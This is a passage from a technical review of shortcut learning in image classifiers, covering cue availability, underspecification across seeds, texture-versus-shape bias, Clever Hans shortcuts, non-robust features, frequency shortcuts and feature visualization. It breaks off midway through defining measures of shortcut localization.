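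Removing a cue makes a picture unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity alone could lower a score. A network trained only on symbols fell from 100% to 68% when scatter appeared next to them. A better test kept both cues but made the scatter indicate the wrong class in 23% of the pictures. The network trained on both cues scored about 76% on this test, roughly what it would score by using only the scatter. When Wolnitza and Dellen also made the scatter misleading in 23% of the training pictures, networks with 100 hidden units learned both cues, scoring 85% on symbols alone and 77% on scatter alone.

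### An available cue against a reliable one

These experiments rank cues, but they give little idea of how much reliability an easy cue can lose and still win. Hermann and colleagues wrote a program that generates examples in which predictivity and availability vary separately. Each example has a class y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue. Both come from bell curves with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c, and within each class they have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of each number indicates a class. A cue's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign is right:

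ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2)),

where erf, the error function, gives areas under the bell curve. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.

The program then turns the hidden numbers into an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length one, and α is a cue's amplification. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input without making it more reliable. The program can also make a cue harder to extract by passing it through several layers of a random network, which the researchers call nesting.

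Some reliance on a shortcut is justified if the shortcut carries information, so the researchers compare each network with the statistically best classifier. They test it on a 30 by 30 grid of values for z_s and z_c. On half of this grid, the two cues point to different classes. If a network follows the shortcut on a share q of these conflict cases, its reliance is

2q − 1,

provided its answers agree with each cue at least half the time overall. Reliance is +1 if it always follows the shortcut and −1 if it never does. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's.

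With an 85% shortcut and a 90% core cue, the best classifier follows the shortcut in about 16% of conflict cases, when the shortcut's value is extreme and the core cue's is close to zero. Its reliance is therefore −0.67. A network that split the conflict cases evenly would have a reliance of 0 and a bias of 0.67. A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the best classifier does, though it may rely on the core cue just as much as on the shortcut.

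Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples, and the results are averages over ten runs. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favored the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored the shortcut even when it was less reliable. The researchers also found that:

- Deeper networks had a larger bias, with a shortcut that was 64 times as strong as the core cue and right 85% of the time.
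- Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than otherwise identical networks with linear ones, and one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.
- Networks favored a shallowly buried cue over a deeply buried one when both had the same amplitude (in averages over three runs).

In the worked example of sky and wings, a linear classifier eventually stopped favoring the larger cue. The nonlinear networks still favored it after 100 passes through the data. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but training time is also limited in practice.

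A ratio of 64 is extreme. If it came only from repeating a cue across pixels, the shortcut would need to cover 4,096 times as many pixels as the core cue. Hermann and colleagues got the effect with a much milder imbalance when they turned the hidden numbers into pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's color carried the shortcut, and the square's color carried the core cue. They varied the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels, in a picture of about 50,000, and trained an 18-layer convolutional network. When the cues were equally reliable, the bias grew as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network over-relied on the circle even when it was the less reliable cue. Photographs of small ducks on large ponds have a similar imbalance.

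### What the kernel theorem proves

Hermann and colleagues also prove a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel. It concerns how much a network's scoring function changes when the amplitude of a cue changes. They multiply the amplitude a_i of cue i by a factor b_i, compute the new scoring function, and measure its overlap with the old one, where complete overlap is 1. The sensitivity ζ_i is the m-th derivative of this overlap with respect to b_i, at b_i = 1.

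In a linear network, the two sensitivities have the same size for every m, whatever the amplitudes. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative values with zero, the first eight derivatives also agree. The ninth does not:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹.

Everything in this formula is positive except possibly the difference a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂², so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplitude and mean. If the cues are equally reliable, this is the cue with the larger amplitude. If sky is right 85% of the time and wings 90%, the network is more sensitive to sky once sky's amplitude is about 24% greater.

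Hermann and colleagues take this to show that shortcut bias is inevitable in such networks. The theorem gives the direction of the bias, but the effect it describes is tiny. Because the first eight derivatives are equal, a 10% increase in one cue's amplitude changes the overlap by the same amount as a 10% increase in the other's, to within one part in a trillion. The proof also assumes that examples lie close to their class centers and replaces the true kernel with a quadratic approximation. The evidence for a bias of practical size therefore comes from the experiments.

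### From generated data to photographs

For more natural images, the researchers trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset that other researchers had made by pasting cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label in 99% of images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, the networks did better when bird and background agreed and much worse when they conflicted. The best classifier's accuracy changed far less. The results were similar for celebrity photographs, where the core cue was the label "attractive" and the other cue was smiling.

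The background is defined as more available because of this excess reliance, so availability can explain the reliance only if someone can measure or change availability separately. The researchers changed it by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background, removing the background's color, blurring it or adding noise. Each change made the networks rely on the bird more often in conflict pictures. The researchers did at least 500 training runs for each kind of change, and the results also held for a network already trained on ImageNet and given only a new final layer.

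An engineer can use these results to predict the direction of a change. For example, if the photographers crop their duck pictures more tightly, the classifier will probably rely more on the duck. But an engineer cannot use them to calculate, from a new set of photographs, whether the classifier will rely more on the duck than on the pond after such a change.

### The order of training

A cue's reliability can also change partway through training, for instance when an engineer starts from a network already trained on other pictures. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often a texture matched the correct class early in training, then tested the networks on pictures where texture and object indicated different classes.

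The first task had four shapes and four textures, with shape as the correct answer. A small convolutional network trained normally reached 89% on pictures like its training set but only 6% on conflict pictures, which it nearly always classified by texture. A network trained first on shapes with random textures reached 88% on the ordinary pictures and 81% on the conflict pictures. The early training pictures therefore changed which rule the network learned, while barely changing its ordinary test score. Degrading the early pictures while leaving the texture predictive did not have the same benefit, so the reliability of the cue seems to matter more than the quality of the picture.

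The advantage was much more fragile with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers laid an artificial texture over each photograph and trained two kinds of network, each with three random seeds. They then continued training on photographs whose textures were highly predictive. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on conflict pictures.

| How often texture matched the class early on | Before the later training | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
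|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One pass removed most of the benefit of texture being unreliable early in training, and by the end every network relied on texture. An early phase can therefore determine the outcome in one task but have no lasting effect in another. To forecast the outcome, an engineer would need to know the whole training schedule, including how long the last phase will run.

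Park and colleagues also took seven fixed ways of representing a picture, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a final classifier on top of each. Average accuracy on conflict pictures was 57% when the texture matched the class at chance level, 45% when it matched 75% of the time, and 11% when it always matched. The steep final drop makes sense, because when the texture always matched, no training picture penalized the classifier for relying on it. For the same reason, a classifier trained on airplane photographs that include a few airplanes at the gate could learn something quite different from one trained on photographs that include none.

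### Changing only the seed

All of these experiments look for a rule that connects the training data and method to the outcome. If the outcome also depends on the random seed, no such rule can fully predict it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, which they called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score similarly on the usual test. This matters when those models behave differently in other settings.

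They illustrate it with a model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt = (β − 1/D) I,

where β is the rate of transmission per day and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. With β = 1.25 and D = 1, the difference is 0.25, and with β = 0.3 and D = 20 it is also 0.25. Both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 2% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 53%. If a computer searches for values that fit, the value of D it happens to start from determines which forecast comes out.

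The researchers looked for the same thing in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which differed only in the final stage of training. All the copies of each design scored almost the same on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on heavily distorted versions of the same test pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

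| Test pictures | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated pictures followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's score on ordinary pictures had no clear correlation with its score on distorted ones. Scores on ObjectNet varied less than on pixelated pictures, but still more than chance would explain if the copies were equally good.

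The medical evidence comes from smaller samples. The researchers trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. This result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although only 287 pictures came from the new camera. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration for all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration for the new one.

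They also trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and compared its accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varied more between copies than sampling noise would readily explain for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

The most direct evidence in the same work that copies rely on different cues comes from text, since these image tests show only that copies behave differently. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, using five first-stage training runs, each followed by 20 final-stage runs. They then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on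 the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Versions of one model trained on the same data therefore relied on a stereotype to quite different degrees.

D'Amour and colleagues would expect some failures in every training run, whatever the seed. They call these structural failures and cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Such marks can contain information that is missing from the rest of the picture, so any classifier that does as well as possible on the training data has to use them. With underspecification, by contrast, some of the equally good models would have worked in the new conditions, but nothing in the training procedure selects them.

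### How far separate runs agree

Networks from separate runs also have a lot in common. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks from different starting weights, and all four had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9% on ImageNet. The researchers recorded how strongly each unit in one network responded to the test pictures, then looked for the unit in another network whose responses correlated best with it.

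Many units had a nearly perfect counterpart, with correlations close to 1. For others, the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3, so some features appear in one run but not in another, at least not in a single unit. On average, the matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Some of the mismatch may arise because one network could use six units for what another does with five.

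Two units can also be highly correlated on ordinary photographs even though they detect different things. For example, a unit that responds to sky and a unit that responds to wings will often be active together.

Networks from separate training runs seem to agree more when they learn an easy cue than when they learn a hard one. Hermann and Lampinen compared which pictures such networks represented as similar. The average correlation between networks was 0.62 for those trained to recognize shape and 0.41 for those trained to recognize texture, the harder task. However, untrained networks also reached 0.62, so much of the agreement on shape may come from the architecture.

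One can also compare networks by their mistakes. Two good classifiers will agree on many pictures simply because both are usually right, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) offers a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means that both networks are right or both are wrong. κ is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always succeed and fail on the same pictures.

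The figures from D'Amour and colleagues put a lower limit on κ. If two ResNet-50 copies were each right 75.9% of the time and their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63.4% of pictures. The copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary pictures, so they were both right or both wrong on at least 84%, which makes κ at least 0.56. For BiT, κ is at least 0.73 on ordinary pictures and 0.49 on ObjectNet. The copies' errors are therefore far from independent. Some of this agreement must come from pictures that are hard for any classifier, so it doesn't show that the copies use the same features.

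Copies of a model still give different answers much more often when the pictures are unusual. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 24% of the ordinary pictures in the classes shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet, but on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the figure rose from 9% to 25%.

### Chance and ignorance

An engineer might fail to predict what a classifier will learn for either of two reasons. The outcome may vary from run to run, in which case the failure is partly due to chance. Or the outcome may be the same nearly every time, but the engineer doesn't know what it is. Training a trial model helps a great deal in the second case and much less in the first.

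Suppose that a fraction r of training runs produce a classifier that relies on the background. If the engineer knows that r is either 0.98 or 0.02, but not which, a guess about the next run is right half the time. After one trial run, predicting that the next run will turn out the same way is right 96% of the time, since 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96. If r is 0.5, a prediction is right only half the time, even after a thousand trial runs.

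An observer's ignorance could have made the color result of Scimeca and colleagues hard to predict. Someone who had never seen such an experiment might have expected the networks to rely on shape, but after seeing one run they could have predicted the other nine. The networks that Wolnitza and Dellen trained on both cues were similarly consistent across five runs. In both experiments, one cue was much easier to learn than the others. When two cues are almost equally easy to learn, small differences in the starting weights are more likely to determine which one a network uses, though none of these experiments tested close ties systematically.

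Even in the experiments on underspecification, much of the outcome was repeatable, though more detailed predictions were left more to chance. Pixelation cut the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. After testing one copy on pixelated pictures, an engineer could usually have predicted another copy's score to within a few points, but not nearly as well how that copy would label a particular ObjectNet picture.

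A trial run is informative only if it closely resembles the real one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a single extra pass through different data reversed what the networks relied on. The engineer also has to test the trial model with pictures that separate the cues, so a trial run can miss a cue nobody has thought of, like the unlabeled one the networks appeared to use in the photographs of faces.

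## What trained image classifiers turned out to use

Researchers do not choose the cues in ordinary photographs, so they have to train a network and then investigate which cues it uses. Several of these investigations contradicted specialists' expectations.

### Texture instead of shape

Until about 2018, many specialists thought that image classifiers recognize objects by their shape. The usual account, in which successive layers respond to edges, then parts, then objects, implied this. There was also some evidence against this view, since networks could still classify pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall shape and left only the texture, and they did badly on sketches.

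Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks), tested the two ideas against each other with cue-conflict images. A program made these by repainting one picture with the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The 1,280 images came from 16 classes, including airplane, bird and boat. Volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a class. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

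The usual score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose shape over texture 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks were trained on ImageNet, so someone who had correctly predicted a preference for texture would still not have known how strong it would be in each design.

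Small patches of an ImageNet photograph contain a lot of information about its class. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without relating distant patches to one another. The right class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When they trained and tested the patch network on these pictures, its score fell to 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose to 81%, which shows that the same architecture can learn to prefer either texture or shape.

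### Where the preference came from

Convolutional networks can learn to use shape even though convolution applies small filters, so their design alone does not explain this result. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks directly on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. In one set, many small copies of one letter formed a different, large letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

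The researchers then examined how engineers prepare ImageNet photographs. In the standard procedure, the network trains on random crops, some of which contain only 8% of the picture. Hermann and colleagues suspected that such crops often cut off an object's outline but keep its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, as they had predicted. They also went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time:

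| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With color distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture as well | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With stronger distortion and longer training as well | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Training objectives and architectures had smaller effects. Engineers had adopted random crops because they improve accuracy, and the preference for texture was a side effect. Someone who had thought about the crops could have predicted the direction of this effect, though probably not its size.

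In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen networks' preference for shape by imitating the development of human sight from birth to age 25. Their networks trained first on blurred, pale, low-contrast pictures and gradually moved on to clear ones. Training ResNet-50 this way on 1.5 million photographs raised its shape bias from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, at 65.0% against 63.0%.

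Earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur. But when Lu and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on a smaller collection, blur alone gave a shape bias of only 0.41, while the development of contrast sensitivity gave 0.73. That difference is large, but they trained only one network for each combination, so small differences between combinations mean little.

### A disputed measurement

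Later researchers questioned whether the cue-conflict test measures what its name suggests. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more space than the shape. The volunteers also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds evidence for the first objection. Removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

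Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a beak. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

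| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape. Their evidence against texture is weaker than their title suggests, because by their own measure the smoothing left about half of the texture in place. Shuffling 36 pieces also breaks up any pattern larger than a piece. Both teams' results are compatible with the idea that a basic ResNet-50 recognizes objects largely by small-scale detail, but the teams disagree about whether to call that detail texture or shape.

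Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias score, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

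Their alternative shows each cue by itself and ranks all the classes by the network's scores. If the right class has rank r, the picture earns 1/r, so second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Averaging over pictures gives one sensitivity for shape and one for texture, and

texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity).

ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 by this measure, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, but the two numbers measure different things. Kim and colleagues took their shapes from classes such as clocks and their textures from classes such as strawberries, so their test measures how well a network can use each cue. The cue-conflict images test which cue it follows when both are present. Even so, specialists have been able to study the trained ResNet-50 for years and still disagree about which kind of cue it prefers,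 so a forecast made before training could hardly have settled the question.

### Newer models

The figures from 2018 describe convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. Many current models learn from images together with text, and they rely more on shape. Among the networks Burgert and colleagues tested, the CLIP model in the table above came closest to people. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision transformers, are also biased toward shape by Kim and colleagues' measure.

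Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, rely on shape more than the old networks did but less than people do. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured shape biases from about 53% to 74% when the models chose from a list of classes. By changing only the wording of the question, they could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. Predicting which cue such a model will use would require knowing the question as well as the training.

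Networks trained only on ImageNet-like pictures still tend to rely more on texture than on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet mostly followed texture, and that adding guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that the balance between texture and shape also varies considerably between kinds of object, so an average over 16 classes may not reflect the balance for airplanes or birds.

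A model can prefer shape and still be bad at recognizing shapes. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on ordinary pictures and then on white silhouettes of the same objects against black. On 100 ImageNet classes, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.55% on the pictures to 17.12% on the silhouettes. For 137 of the 200 bird species in another collection, no model recognized a single silhouette, although many of those species have nearly the same outline.

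The collapse that Baranwal and colleagues describe as universal varies widely in their own figures. On a collection of thin objects, the average score of 16 open models fell only from 47.5% to 46.5%. On pictures of Pokémon characters, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.59% in color and 27.41% in silhouette, while GPT-4.1 dropped from 78.97% to 49.48%. The losses can't be attributed to texture alone, because silhouettes also lack color, background and the lines inside an object, and the researchers shrank them to at most 200 pixels.

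Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness with shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. Even when asked to look for a shape, GPT-4o found 15.17% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.24% and Llama 4 Scout 12.47%. Their own shape-trained ResNet-50, a far smaller network, found 36.21%. The three larger models date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may perform differently.

### Backgrounds, borders and tags

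The background of a photograph can contain enough information for a network to classify it without seeing the object. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith cite an earlier finding that networks are far better than people at classifying ImageNet photographs with the object removed.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone did much better than chance. To measure the worst case, the researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object. For up to 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made a network misclassify the picture even though it classified the object alone correctly. More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds less. The nine broad classes in this experiment include birds, but not airplanes or boats.

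Both of the missing classes occur in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the posture of his questioners. The researchers give his name to classifiers that get the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task.

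Their best-known example is also about horses. An older type of classifier, which combined hand-designed measurements of the picture, recognized horses about as well as a neural network did. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's tag in the corner, and the classifier relied on it. Removing the tag could make the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the picture "horse". The same research group had found in 2016 that this type of classifier recognized boats largely by the water around them.

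The neural network used a different shortcut for airplanes. It took only square images as input, so the programmers had made rectangular photographs square by extending the pixels at their edges. In airplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network partly used to recognize the class. When the researchers filled the borders differently, the network's predictions changed considerably.

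The airplane classifier used uniform blue padding at the image border. The padding came from a routine step in preparing the pictures and was not in any of the original photographs. An engineer who predicted that the classifier would use the sky would have been roughly right, but to predict the exact feature, the engineer would also have had to think about how the pictures were prepared.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found these shortcuts with attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed to an answer. Their method starts from the score for a class and works backwards through the network to the pixels, dividing the score at each layer among the units that produced it. A second program sorted the maps for thousands of pictures into groups so that a person could check a few examples from each for anything odd.

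An attribution map can show that a corner tag mattered, but not which property of a region the network used. If the highlighted region is a duck's wing, the network may have used its outline, its color or a texture a few pixels wide. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues note that such maps also don't explain why a network fails on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Some maps are also unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed.

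### Cues that people do not notice

Some cues, unlike a watermark or a blue border, are hard to see even when someone points them out. The evidence for them came from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that these small changes exploit cues that really are correlated with the classes. They call such cues non-robust because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as flaws, caused for instance by too little training data.

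Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplane, bird and ship:

1. The researchers trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and adjusted the pixels slightly until the network tended to give that class as its answer. The changes averaged about 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.
3. They relabeled each altered photograph with the class they had picked. A picture that still looked like a bird might now have the label "airplane".
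4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. One would expect the new network to score about 10%, the level of guessing, because almost all the labels in step 3 look wrong to a person.

In a stricter version, the researchers moved every label to the next class on the list, so that birds became "cat" and ships became "truck". A network that learned to use the visible objects would label real birds "cat" and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on these labels still scored 43.7%. On larger photographs in nine classes, the scores were 87.9% with random labels, 64.4% with shifted labels and 96.6% with normal training.

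The new networks must have learned patterns in the small changes that also occur in real photographs of the same class. Gabriel Goh argued later in 2019 that some of the 63.3% accuracy came from faint traces of ordinary visible cues, but the stricter version of the experiment largely avoids that problem because its visible cues point to the wrong class. The experiment shows that such patterns are enough for fairly good classification, but not how much a network relies on them when visible cues are also available. People may also be able to perceive these patterns to some extent.

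Freiesleben's speculation that people ignore far more useful cues than they use is more plausible given this result. Engineers can't list patterns like these as they can wings, sky and watermarks, because they have no words for them.

Some hidden cues are easier to describe when a picture is treated as a sum of wave patterns, in which slow waves carry broad areas of light and dark and fast waves carry fine detail. Wang and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures in four classes, with one class set apart by a particular range of waves. The network learned that class first whichever range they used, even the very fastest. Networks do learn slowly varying functions first, but the frequency of a function is different from the frequency of the waves in a picture, so this tendency does not imply that they learn slow waves first.

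They then trained networks on ten ImageNet classes and removed one wave frequency at a time to see how much the error rose. For each class, they kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most and tested the network again. They say a class has a frequency shortcut if the network still recognizes many of its pictures from these frequencies alone, and also assigns to that class many pictures of other things reduced to the same frequencies. The table gives both percentages for the classes closest to airplanes, ducks and submarines.

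| Network | Airliner: recognized / wrongly assigned | Hummingbird: recognized / wrongly assigned | Container ship: recognized / wrongly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 / 0.4 | 40 / 2 | 54 / 19 |
| ResNet-50 | 54 / 22 | 0 / 0.2 | 70 / 23 |
| VGG-16 | 18 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 70 / 42 |

All three networks had a shortcut for container ships, but only ResNet-50 had a clear one for airliners, although all three had learned from the same photographs. A trial run with ResNet-18 would therefore have predicted ResNet-50's shortcut for ships but missed the one for airliners. The test had only 50 pictures per class, but the difference between 8% and 54% is too large to be due to the chance selection of pictures.

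Training on repainted pictures had made networks rely more on shape, but it also gave ResNet-18 a new frequency shortcut for Siamese cats. When shown pictures with only the frequencies of that shortcut left, the network recognized 98% of the cats and also labeled 55% of the other pictures "Siamese cat". Wang and colleagues conclude that frequency shortcuts can consist of shape as well as texture. We cannot tell from their percentages whether the airliner pattern came from the sky, the fuselage or something else. An attribution map would not help much, because each frequency is a wave that extends over the whole picture.

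In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pixels that contributed least to a network's answer, for as long as the network remained confident. On CIFAR-10, networks were still confident with 95% of the picture gone, which leaves about 51 of 1,024 pixels. People could not make out any object in what remained, so the networks' confidence did not show that they had found something recognizable.

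New networks trained only on the leftover pixels could still classify the leftover pixels of other pictures, so the patterns in those pixels did correlate with the classes. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network confidently assigns a class based on pixels in which people see no evidence for it.

### What networks contain

All these experiments change the picture and record the classifier's answer. Researchers also examine the network itself, often by feature visualization. They keep the weights fixed and adjust a picture, starting from random noise, until it strongly activates some unit or produces a high score for some class.

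In 2015 the Google engineers Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka used this method to produce pictures of dumbbells, and the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. Presumably, so many of the training photographs showed weightlifters holding dumbbells that the network treated the arm as part of the object. Apparently nobody had predicted this, although, as with the sky behind airplanes, someone who thought about how people photograph dumbbells could have.

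Such a picture shows something that raises the score, but not how much the arm contributes in an ordinary photograph or whether the network would recognize a dumbbell on the floor. The pictures can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualization produced arbitrary images, without changing how the networks classified ordinary photographs. Nobody had tampered with the Google network, but the result means a visualization needs to be checked against other evidence.

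Researchers found some features this way that nobody had expected. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues described units in an early layer of GoogLeNet that respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Earlier accounts of such layers had concentrated on edges, curves and colors. The units are easy to explain in hindsight, since a photographer who focuses on a duck usually blurs the pond behind it, and a change from sharp to blurred often marks the outline of an object. The researchers found similar units in several other networks, so we can now predict that a new network will probably have some too.

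Something similar may exist in animals. In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues describe cells that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to a texture in the other, regardless of the exact position of the texture's elements. The division between the two parts tends to match object boundaries where the level of detail changes. The resemblance is close but not exact, because the mouse cells also need a particular fixed pattern.

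If a learned shortcut sat in one part of a network, an engineer could remove it there. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way, using planted cues that included watermarks and the backgrounds of pasted-in birds. They trained parts of a network on photographs with a shortcut and other parts on the same photographs without one, then measured errors on pictures where the shortcut was useless.

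Write E(early, late) for the error rate, where each entry says whether those layers trained on shortcut data (S) or clean data (C). The total damage is E(S, S) − E(C, C). Tsoy and Konstantinov divide it in two ways to obtain two measures for the early layers:

encoding = E(S, S) − E(C, S)

forgetting = E(S, C) − E(C, C).

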